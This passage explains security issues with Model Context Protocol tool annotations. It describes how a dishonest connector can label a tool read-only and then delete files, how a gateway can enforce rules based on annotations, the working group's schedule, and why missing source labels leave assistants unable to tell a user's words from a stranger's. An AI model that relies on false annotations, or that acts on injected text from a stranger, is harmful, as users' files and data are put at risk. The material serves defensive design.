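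The project warns that a dishonest connector can describe a tool as read-only and then delete files, so assistants must not rely on annotations from connectors they don't trust. Even an honest annotation has no effect unless other software acts on it. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) puts that software in a gateway between the assistant and its connectors, which intercepts every tool call and applies rules based on the annotations. A company could use such a gateway without waiting for each assistant's maker to build in the same checks.

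The group that works on annotations makes recommendations to the Model Context Protocol project but can't change the standard. The project plans its next version for 30 March 2027, and any proposal that isn't final by about mid-January will have to wait for a later version.

Much of the information needed for labels already exists. A calendar service records who organised each event, and a mail service records whether a message passed its sender checks. If a connector passes on only the text, the assistant can't reliably tell which words came from Hana and which from a stranger.
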